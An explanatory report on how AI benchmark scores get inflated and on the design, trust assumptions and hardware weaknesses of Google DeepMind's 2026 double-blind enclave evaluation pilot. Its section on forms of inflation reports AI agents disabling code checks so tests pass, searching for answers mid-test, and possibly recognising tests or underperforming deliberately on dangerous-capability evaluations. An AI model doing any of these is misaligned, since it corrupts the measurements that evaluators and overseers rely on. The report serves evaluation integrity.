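# Cheating on AI benchmarks and what Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluations can prevent

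## What a benchmark score claims and how it can be inflated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, or requests for dangerous information that a model should refuse. The score is usually the percentage of tasks on which the model's output met the rule. Companies publish scores when they release a model, buyers consult them when choosing one, and policymakers use them as evidence of what a model can do and how safe it is.

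The underlying method is older than today's systems. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls it "one simple trick": split the data in two, let model builders do anything they like with the first part (the training set), and rank their models on the second (the test set). The test questions should not have appeared in a model's training data, because a learning program can do well on familiar questions simply by storing their answers.

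A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text. Its developer, the company that trains and owns it, gathers this training data itself, much of it from the public web, and rarely shows it to anyone. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trust that the test questions were not in the training data. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and copy the model.

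### From the sampled questions to all the others

A model's score on 400 questions matters to most people as evidence of how it would do on the far larger number of similar questions that users will ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of questions like them. The two can differ even when nobody cheats, because a benchmark is a sample and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. An estimate of generalized accuracy therefore has a wider margin of error than an estimate of benchmark accuracy. NIST points out that the difference between two models may be statistically significant on the benchmark's fixed questions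 but not across the broader universe.

The margin of error on an honest test is easy to compute. Suppose a model answers 280 of 400 questions correctly, a score of 70%. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question results divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 65.5% to 74.5%. If the questions are a fair sample and the model saw none of them beforehand, that interval is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

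Now suppose that 100 of the 400 questions were in the training data and the model memorised their answers, while on fresh questions of the same kind it is right 60% of the time. It will get the 100 right, and 180 of the other 300, which again makes 280. The score is 70% and the interval is the same as before, but the true figure of 60% lies outside it. A longer test would not help if the same share of it had leaked, because the interval would narrow around 70%. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the test and answers fresh questions with accuracy *g*, its expected score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*. This overstates *g* by *m*(1 − *g*), so a given leak inflates a weaker model's score more.

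The inference can also fail when no question has leaked, because people adapt to a test too. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how this happens in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and each time learn their score on the same held-out data. Every choice they base on those scores fits the next model a little more closely to that sample. This effect can be small, though. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle with the final rankings, which relied on a separate test set that the organisers used only once. They found little sign of substantial overfitting, which means fitting a sample at the expense of everything outside it. But those entrants knew that an unused test would decide the final ranking, whereas a developer that publishes a benchmark score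 usually faces no second test.

### The forms of inflation

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works, in a way that undermines the measurement. They write for CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government. Their definition covers what models do, but developers' actions also inflate scores, and both mislead people who read the scores.

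The most familiar form of inflation is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. This can happen when a benchmark's author posts the questions online, a program that collects web pages for a developer copies them, and the developer trains its next model on them. A semantic duplicate, which is a training item that poses the same problem as a test question in different words, can inflate the score in a similar way, and a search for matching text won't find it.

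Training for the test means shaping a model to do well on a known benchmark's kind of task, with or without its actual questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give a simple example in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the owner of a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, knows that an outside evaluator will measure only the share of actual positives the program catches, the owner can tune it to flag more of everything. This raises the measured rate but worsens every other measure of how well the program sorts. Training for the test is hard to distinguish from honest improvement, since training a model on a great deal of mathematics may well make it better at mathematics. The score misleads to the extent that it rises by more than the skill does.

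Selective reporting is testing many versions or settings and publishing only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) identifies the developer as Meta and places the tests in the months before it released Llama 4. Luck affects any score, and the best of 27 scores is likely to reflect a good deal of good luck.

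A model can also exploit the grader, scoring points through a flaw in the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task. This is mainly a problem with agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. In CAISI's own test records, Hamin and Edelman found models that had disabled the checks in a piece of code so that it would pass its tests. Other models searched the internet for the answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman call these searches "solution contamination", but they belong with the flaws in the environment because the model gets the answer during the test rather than from its training data.

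The last form of inflation is behaving one way during a test and another way in use. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. The corresponding ability in an AI model, recognising that it is being tested, is called evaluation awareness. This form can also involve lowering a score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so a model that deliberately does badly will look safer than it is. Developers take this possibility seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, gives "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" its own heading in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

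### Accident, intent, and who is responsible

Contamination often happens by accident, when a web crawler collects a page of test questions, but someone can also put the questions into the training data on purpose. Selective reporting is a human decision. Every developer tests many versions of a model as part of ordinary engineering, and the fault lies in reporting only some of the results. Training for the test ranges from deliberate gaming to a team's natural wish to fix whatever its model is worst at.

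The model itself exploits the grader, often against its developer's wishes. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a program rewards whatever scores well. A careless reward can teach the model to look for loopholes. Either the model or its developer can be responsible when a model behaves differently under test. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer would not need software like Volkswagen's to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could supply one version of the model to the evaluator and another to its customers.

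Whether a score was inflated deliberately or by accident matters little for its validity. CAISI's researchers do not try to establish whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule. According to NIST, measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy. A contract may deter a developer from misusing test questions, but it does little to keep a copy in a forgotten log out of the next training run.

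### Handing over the questions or handing over the weights

The natural defence against contamination is to keep the test questions secret, since a model cannot memorise questions it was never trained on. NIST started a programme in 2026 that tests models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes. Secrecy is easy for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, because the evaluator can download the weights and run the test on its own machines.

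Testing a proprietary model requires sharing either the questions or the model's weights, because a computer needs both in the same place to produce an answer. Usually the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's programming interface (API), the channel that paying customers use, and they arrive on the developer's computers in plain text. The developer could keep the questions after a single test. Some of them may also be sensitive, since a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain information that would help an attacker.

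The alternative is for the developer to send the model's weights to the evaluator, but developers have strong reasons to refuse. In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who stole the weights would have the product. Evaluators who do get direct access tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer protected a benchmark by giving an outside evaluator readable weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

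Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P* be what a party wants to keep private and *R* what it requires from the other party, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem exists when each party requires something the other wants to keep private, so that *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. The second overlap is less firm, because a developer may not need to read the questions. It wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles the model securely, and watching the evaluator's activity is the obvious way to get it. If another arrangement could give the same assurance, the developer could do without the questions.

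Until recently, developers usually protected an evaluator's test questions through zero-logging arrangements, promising not to store what the evaluator sent and backing the promise with contracts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write for Google DeepMind that such safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential". That may well be true, but evaluators have had no evident way to check it, so some have limited what they send. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set, because they regarded any question sent through a commercial API as at risk. Evaluators have also had little leverage to ask for stronger protection, since the tests are mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline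 to take part.

### The pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither the questions nor the model's weights had to be exposed. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on independent audits of AI companies, tested the model on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry and academic consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that had never been given to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. The computation ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware also produced a signed statement, called an attestation,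 of which software the enclave had loaded. The partners published the method but no score. Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous, because it was the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family and had been on general release for thirteen months.

The partners call the arrangement a double-blind evaluation, meaning that the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. The term comes from medicine, where the patient is one of the blind parties, but here the model being tested is given every question.

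Google makes a fairly specific promise for the method. Isaac and colleagues open with the example of a student who sees the exam paper in advance and whose perfect mark then means nothing. They present the technique as a way to "prevent benchmark contamination" and to protect sensitive data. They do not say that it stops a developer from training for a known kind of test, or a model from recognising one. The technical report begins with a broader problem. Trask and colleagues ask whether the public can trust benchmarks at all, and their first piece of evidence is the developer with 27 variants, a case of selective reporting that required no leaked questions. Their remedy is to keep the questions and the weights secret. The question for each form of inflation, including contamination, is whether a double-blind evaluation rules it out, makes it harder, or has no effect on it.

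## How the double-blind evaluation works, step by step

Chip manufacturers developed secure enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider they do not entirely trust. In the pilot's technical report, Trask and colleagues describe two ways such a provider could abuse its position. It could read any data on its machines, violating the customer's privacy, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results, violating what they call veracity. An enclave is supposed to guarantee both privacy and veracity. A double-blind evaluation needs more than this because the enclave has two users, the developer and the evaluator, and each wants protection from the other as well as from the cloud provider.

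### How an enclave protects one user

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so a user can confirm remotely that a signature came from a genuine chip and not from a program imitating one.

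For privacy, the chip uses a different key, which it creates each time an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with this key. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A technician who opened the machine and copied the memory or the disk would get only scrambled data.

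Veracity depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula computes from files. Changing a single letter of a file produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The enclave computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with the chip's private key, producing a signed statement called the attestation. A user who knows the hash of the program that should be running can compare it with the hash in the attestation to check that the enclave loaded that program.

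A matching hash offers little protection if the software itself is unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in after the user had checked the hash and change the code. Enclaves therefore run modified versions of ordinary software that disable the keyboard, screen and remote login and let programs send out few or no messages. A flaw anywhere between the chip and the application could undo the protection, so the attestation has to cover every layer. Starting with the firmware, each layer hashes the next before handing control to it, through the operating system and up to the application.

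The user also needs to know what code a given hash stands for. The design relies on reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get a bit-for-bit identical file with the same hash. Users can do this themselves or leave it to someone they trust. Every honest rebuild gives the same hash, so one person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, because their source code is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the user already relies on the manufacturer for the signature, and because these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud provider cannot alter them to attack a particular one.

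Before sending any data, the user's software checks the enclave's attestation. The software sends the enclave a random number that the new attestation must include, so the operator cannot reuse an old attestation. It traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares each hash with the expected value. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The user's encrypted connection depends on that key, so the data can go only to the enclave that passed the checks. The pilot fell short of this standard in some respects. For example, outsiders could not reproduce every build.

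### From one user to two

None of this protects two users from each other. If the developer writes the program, its last line could send the developer a copy of the test questions. The attestation would still be valid, because it certifies which program is running, not whether that program is good for the evaluator. Both parties have to know what the program does, and agree to it, before either sends anything.

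Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program that takes each person's balance, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, use the signed hash to confirm that the enclave has loaded it, and then upload their balances. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data private. Carly Tryens of AVERI, quoted by MINT Research, describes the approach as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

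How much the millionaires learn about each other depends on the program they agreed to. A single answer reveals little. But if one of them could repeat the comparison with invented balances, she could halve the possible range of the other's balance each time. Thirty comparisons would reveal any balance below a billion dollars to the nearest dollar. Shutting down after one answer therefore matters as much to their privacy as the encryption does. The agreed program also determines how much an evaluator learns about a model, since an evaluation has to reveal something.

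### Code that neither side will show

The millionaires could read the whole program because it contained no secrets. An evaluation is harder because its code may contain secrets. The developer supplies the inference code, which turns the weights and a question into an answer and may reveal how the company builds its models. The evaluator often supplies code that scores and analyses the answers, and may also want to keep its methods private. If each side hides part of its code, the other can no longer check that the hidden part won't copy its data out.

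Trask and colleagues propose treating hidden code as a series of steps so elementary that none of them is secret. Inference code consists largely of arithmetic on big arrays of numbers, and developers can write it with public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. Individual operations, such as adding two arrays, are public, while the trade secret is which operations the code performs and in what order. The libraries also clearly separate functions that only calculate from functions that use a network.

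A developer can redact sensitive passages of its code if they call only functions on an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it would leave. When the developer submits the code, a program called syft-restrict checks that the redacted passages call only approved functions. The evaluator reads the rest of the code, receives a certified statement that the redacted passages comply, and can then approve the code without seeing them.

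The argument is that if no single step can send data out, no combination of steps can. This is convincing for data sent over the network, but the evaluation's result also leaves the enclave, and hidden code can influence it. Redacted inference code could in principle encode the test questions in the model's output. This would help the developer only if the developer, as well as the evaluator, received the output.

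The developer faces the opposite risk, that the evaluator's hidden code copies some of the weights into its results. Trask and colleagues would restrict that code to functions that neither leak intellectual property nor access a network, but they do not explain how to recognise a function that leaks. The same operation, such as copying an array, can be harmless in one program and leak weights in another. Approving a list of functions is therefore not enough, and the parties also need to agree on what may leave the enclave and who receives it. In the pilot, some of Google's code did not go through this check, which AVERI knew and accepted.

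### The seven steps

PySyft, an open-source library that OpenMined has been developing since 2017, manages the exchange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes it as the core of an infrastructure that can combine secure enclaves with several other privacy techniques. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that much of the organisation's work went into practical problems that academic research had largely overlooked, such as how a company can write software to run on another company's data when it may not see the data.

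With PySyft, Trask and colleagues divide an evaluation into seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One party launches the enclave, perhaps at a cloud provider, and pays for it. This party gets one privilege that the other lacks, which is the ability to switch the enclave off.
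3. Each party separately uses PySyft to request the signed hash of the enclave's software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark. The other party downloads the mock and tests its own code on it. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface, as most language models do.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, with any redactions.
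6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with the statement that the hidden passages call only approved functions. It reviews the code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

In this sequence, the real questions and weights enter the enclave before anyone has approved the code that will use them. The software that both parties checked in step 3 protects them in the meantime, because it will not run anything without both approvals. A party that dislikes what it finds in step 6 can refuse approval. Each new computation needs new approval from both sides, which also deals with the problem of the millionaire who keeps asking.

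A programmer who cannot see the benchmark still needs to know its format, such as whether each question is a single line of text or a conversation. A mock version has the same format but made-up content, so the programmer can use it to find mistakes in the code before the real run. This matters because neither side can look inside the real run to find them.

The host can end a test early by switching the enclave off. This does not let the host read anything, and the evaluator would notice that no result had arrived. Ending a test early could still matter in a dispute, because a developer that hosted the enclave could stop a test it had second thoughts about, and the evaluator could only report the interruption.

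### The trial with GPT-2

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used a public model and public data. GPT-2, a small model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that does most of a model's arithmetic) with enclave features.

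Each organisation ran a server that held its asset and a mock version of it. A researcher from either side could write an evaluation using the mocks and submit it with rules on what data could go in, what could come out and how the code could run. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code. The enclave fetched the real assets over an encrypted channel, ran the evaluation, sent the result only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down. Both organisations could read a log of every action in the project.

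The main question was whether two organisations could agree in this way, and how long it would take. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving. The total is surely close to a minimum, because the participants had no real secrets to lose and only five questions to ask. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, though they do not say how long either took in the pilot.

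Another limit of the trial was that the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2 but would not have been with a commercial model. Because both sides had to sign all the code, a developer could keep its model's weights private but not the model's design. The approved-function scheme is meant to remove that obstacle. Participants also complained about having to deal with so much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Trask and colleagues adopt this as a long-term goal in the 2026 report.

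Before the 2026 pilot, MLCommons had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that the pilot later used. The partners say the pilot was new because it tested one organisation's real proprietary language model on another's real closed benchmark inside an enclave.

### The two runs on Gemini

For the pilot, Google streamed the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into an enclave on its own cloud, whereas the cloud used in 2024 belonged to neither party. The machine had an Intel processor that encrypts the main memory and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of its own memory. A server program written by Google ran the model, and other programs in the enclave reached it through a channel that works only within one machine.

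Encryption slows a computer down by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues. They take this figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the H100, and report no measurement of their own. Even a slowdown several times larger would hardly matter for a one-off test of a small model.

The size of the machine is a more serious limit. The most capable models need many GPUs working together, and the partners next aim to extend the method to encrypted clusters. According to the write-up of the 2024 trial, this could create new leaks, because the timing of messages between GPUs may reveal something about the model.

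AVERI carried out the first of the two evaluations. Its founder, Miles Brundage, had announced plans for audit pilots when he introduced the institute. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute did not really intend to become an auditor, and that the pilots were meant "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". The Gemini evaluation fits that aim because it demonstrates that the method works at all. AVERI took no payment for it, according to a reply by Brundage that MINT Research quotes. As a policy, AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

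AILuminate, the source of AVERI's questions, tests whether a model responds safely to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private and half public for practice. The pilot used a selection from a separate reserve set, which MLCommons keeps so that it can replace prompts over time. The selection covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts the selection contained.

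Companies that supplied the prompts had worked under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely, even within the working groups that wrote the benchmark's rules. Representatives of AVERI, the evaluator, belonged to those groups and so helped decide what counted as a violation. This helps AVERI apply the rules correctly, but it also makes AVERI less independent of the benchmark than of the model.

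In an ordinary AILuminate test, specialised models check each response for violations of the guidelines, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. In the pilot, AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs. Because the graders and the selection of prompts were both different, a score from the pilot would not have been directly comparable with the grades that MLCommons publishes.

The technical report is inconsistent about what AVERI received. Its diagram of the method shows the enclave sending "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, but its account of the experiment describes AVERI decrypting the outputs and evaluating them. If only aggregate metrics left the enclave, a program inside it must have done the grading, and AVERI could not have checked a doubtful grade against the model's answer. If AVERI received the full outputs, its staff could read every response, and Google disclosed more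 of its model's output, though only what a paying customer could get by asking the same questions. The written account is probably accurate. MINT Research's summary of AVERI's own report also describes AVERI alone decrypting and grading the run, and OpenMined confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The report also refers to two versions of the AILuminate benchmark. According to the introduction, the prompts come from version 1.0, but the description of the experiment refers to the hazards and violation criteria of version 1.4. Both can be true if AVERI applied the newer criteria to the older prompts, but Trask and colleagues do not say that it did. Anyone repeating the evaluation would need to know, because a response that violates one version of the criteria may be acceptable under another.

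Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own evaluation. Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts, their language, or who graded the outputs. The run does show that the method was not tailored to a single evaluator or benchmark. It is also closer to the use Google DeepMind emphasises, since Isaac and colleagues expect the technique to be particularly important for evaluations by government bodies and for tests of cybersecurity skills.

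The technical report gives no scores for either run. According to MINT Research, AVERI sent Google a confidential report after its evaluation, with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, so Google learned something about how its model had done, but the public did not. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from any part of the benchmark other than the official ones MLCommons releases. That rule would presumably have covered AVERI's results, although Trask and colleagues do not mention it. It would not have covered the Singapore results, because the prompts there belonged to the institute.

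## What the secrecy guarantee rests on

Google DeepMind states the guarantee without conditions. "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", write Isaac and colleagues. The technical report is more careful. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave does not make spying impossible. It creates a situation in which the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to spy. Written out in full, the guarantee is a conditional. The questions stay secret if:

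- the chip makers protect their signing keys and vouch only for genuine chips;
- the cloud operator does not tamper with the machine;
- the software loaded into the enclave has no hole in it and matches its published source;
- the code that both sides approved sends nothing out.

The questions can leak if any one of these four conditions fails. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud, wrote much of the software and supplied the code that ran the model, so three of the four depended largely on the company being tested.

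### The chip makers

The machine in the pilot had an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, so the evaluators had to trust both companies. CENSUS, a security firm in Athens, examined an early-access version of the same type of Google Cloud machine in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The main attestation checks worked as expected, but CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestations. Intel could therefore alter an attestation, sign it again and produce a certificate chain that any customer's software would accept. CENSUS considers such tampering unlikely, and its discovery would ruin the product.

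Outsiders can check some of Intel's software. CENSUS rebuilt the program that signs attestations and got the same hash as Intel's version. It could not do this for the TDX module, which isolates an enclave from the rest of the machine, because Intel offered no way to reproduce the module at the time.

A government could also compel the chip maker to help break the encryption. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship, though the author admits this is speculative ("TEE", for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave). If they do, a secret legal order to the chip maker, combined with one to the cloud provider, would defeat the encryption. Such orders would not help Google train on anyone's questions,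 but they would matter to a foreign government body such as Singapore's institute, whose prompts ran on an American company's cloud and American companies' chips.

### The software in the enclave

The method calls for reproducible builds, but the operating system in the pilot, part of Google's Confidential Space service, did not have them. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without them can produce an identical file. An evaluator can read the source and confirm that the enclave loaded the file Google published, but has to trust that Google built the file from that source.

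Trask and colleagues disclose this gap but do not mention a similar one in the firmware that starts the virtual machine before the operating system loads. Google signs this firmware, so customers can confirm they have the official version. In April 2025, however, CENSUS found that Google did not publish the source code, so customers had to trust the firmware blindly or reverse-engineer it. The Ritual employee's post describes the same situation and adds that Google compiles the firmware with in-house tools that outsiders don't have.

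The technical report accepts closed code in the lowest layers partly because a cloud provider cannot alter them to attack a particular customer. That argument is weaker for this firmware, because Google writes it and can alter it. Unless Google has since published the source, the evaluators in the pilot relied on a closed program written by the company they were testing.

A correct hash can also leave out files that affect what the system runs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports on an outside audit of an enclave service run by Meta, WhatsApp's owner. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough to let an attacker get around the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system read some configuration files after computing its hash, so an insider at Meta could have used those files to load malicious code without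 changing the attestation. Trail of Bits reports that this was fixed. The case is similar to the pilot's because the company running the service was also the one users needed protection from. Trask and colleagues report no comparable audit of the pilot's setup.

### Code that AVERI approved without reading

The approved-function scheme works only if the hidden parts of a program consist of calls to public libraries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used Google's own implementations of some operations. The partners judged that replacing them would take too much engineering for a pilot. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Google's partners told AVERI, which accepted the setup. Trask and colleagues do not say how much of the code went uninspected, or what kept that code from using a network connection.

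The argument that harmless steps can only add up to a harmless program does not apply to the uninspected part. The operating system may still have blocked outgoing traffic whatever the code tried to do, and the code could not have used the results to pass the questions to Google, because only AVERI could decrypt them. The attestation also tied Google to one version of its software. If a court obtained that version in a later dispute, an expert could check what it did. The prospect of such a check might deter a company from planting a leak, but would not prevent it from doing so.

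AVERI's decision was reasonable for a first trial because MLCommons can replace the prompts and nothing depended on the score. A government institute with test questions about cyberattacks would have more to lose.

### When the host is also the party under test

The collusion argument is persuasive for an ordinary cloud customer but less so for an evaluator. A cloud provider gains little from reading a hospital's records. It would need help from a chip maker that gains even less, and either company could lose its business if the plan came out. An evaluator, however, has to keep its questions from Google, which in the pilot also owned the building, the machine and the network.

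Google might not even have needed Intel's help. In Trask and colleagues' design, each participant checks the chip's signature directly, without a central service. In the pilot, however, Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Confidential Space checks the evidence from the hardware and issues a token signed by Google. An evaluator who relies on that token is trusting Google to relay accurately what Intel's chip reported.

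Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this "places Google in the verification path" and requires more trust in the company, but they understate the consequence. Google could issue a false token or hide a leak in the uninspected code without Intel's cooperation. The usual argument is that at least two companies would have to be dishonest for secrecy to fail, but in the pilot as it was run, one would have been enough.

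Nothing suggests that Google did any of this, and the enclave was still safer than an API. Questions sent through an API can be logged without anyone deciding to keep them, whereas an enclave does not keep such copies by default. To obtain the questions, somebody at Google would have had to deliberately forge a token, plant a leak or attack the hardware. The pilot therefore gave strong protection against accidental leaks and weaker protection against deliberate attempts by Google. Since much contamination is accidental, this is a substantial gain, though a smaller one than Isaac and colleagues' unconditional sentence implies.

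### Attacks on the hardware

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting an enclave's memory. That claim is contradicted by *TEE.fail*, an attack on current Intel and AMD enclaves that a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, the year before the pilot. SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access and lets an attacker extract the secret keys that the protection depends on. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat the enclave features of NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI programs without protection while the attestation still looks valid.

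The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the Ritual employee's post, and Intel's own verification software rated a forged attestation at its highest trust level. The attack works on every Intel processor with TDX since the generation that CENSUS found in Google's machines. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of their enclaves' protection, and the post explains that a software update could not repair the weakness. A second attack followed in September 2026, a month after Google announced the pilot. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) says it requires both control of the server and physical access to it.

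Most customers can accept this because a stranger cannot walk into a Google data centre. The Ritual employee's post lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Those measures do not protect customers from Google itself. The attack requires control of the server and physical access to it, and the host already has both. The danger is remote when the host is a disinterested company, but not when the host is also the party being tested.

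Google's signature on the attestation loses some of its value for the same reason. Intel's attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so an ordinary customer may welcome Google's confirmation that the machine is in a Google building rather than in an attacker's possession. But that confirmation doesn't help an evaluator who wants to hide questions from Google itself.

### Why Google would have little reason to cheat

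The best reply on Google's behalf is that anyone can read the source code of PySyft and of the operating system, and that outsiders have validated the build process. A company that broke into its own enclaves would also risk lawsuits and the trust of every customer who pays for them. The Ritual employee's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's firmware more transparent before leaving for Apple in 2025. She argues that no provider would order its staff to steal from customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". She also thinks it is a mistake to try to avoid trusting the host. In her view, confidential computing exists to make it too expensive for anyone to compel a provider to hand over customers' data.

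The argument is convincing for this pilot because cheating would have gained only a set of safety prompts for a small model, and no published score was at stake. There would be more to gain from cheating if a test decided whether a company could release its most valuable model.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught, which varies with the method. According to the post, an attack on the hardware involves several people who obtain the equipment, get it past the guards and install it, and any of them might talk. But a single insider with the right privileges could change the firmware. Glaze's argument also applies to the older zero-logging promises, since a company that fears for its reputation has reason to keep those. The enclave adds to those promises by making them impossible to break without deliberate effort.

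### The leaks of November 2026

Three months after the pilot, evidence about both kinds of protection appeared concerning inference providers, companies that run AI models on their own machines for other businesses. Many of them receive requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' prompts to a provider offering the requested model. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, describes in detail how the security company Dragos tested these providers.

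Over several months, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and a set of fake login keys for an empty cloud account. When someone tried one of the keys, the researchers could tell which prompt they had read. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. In two of the three cases, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a form of zero-logging. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes an explanation: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 of the entry points customers use to reach particular models.

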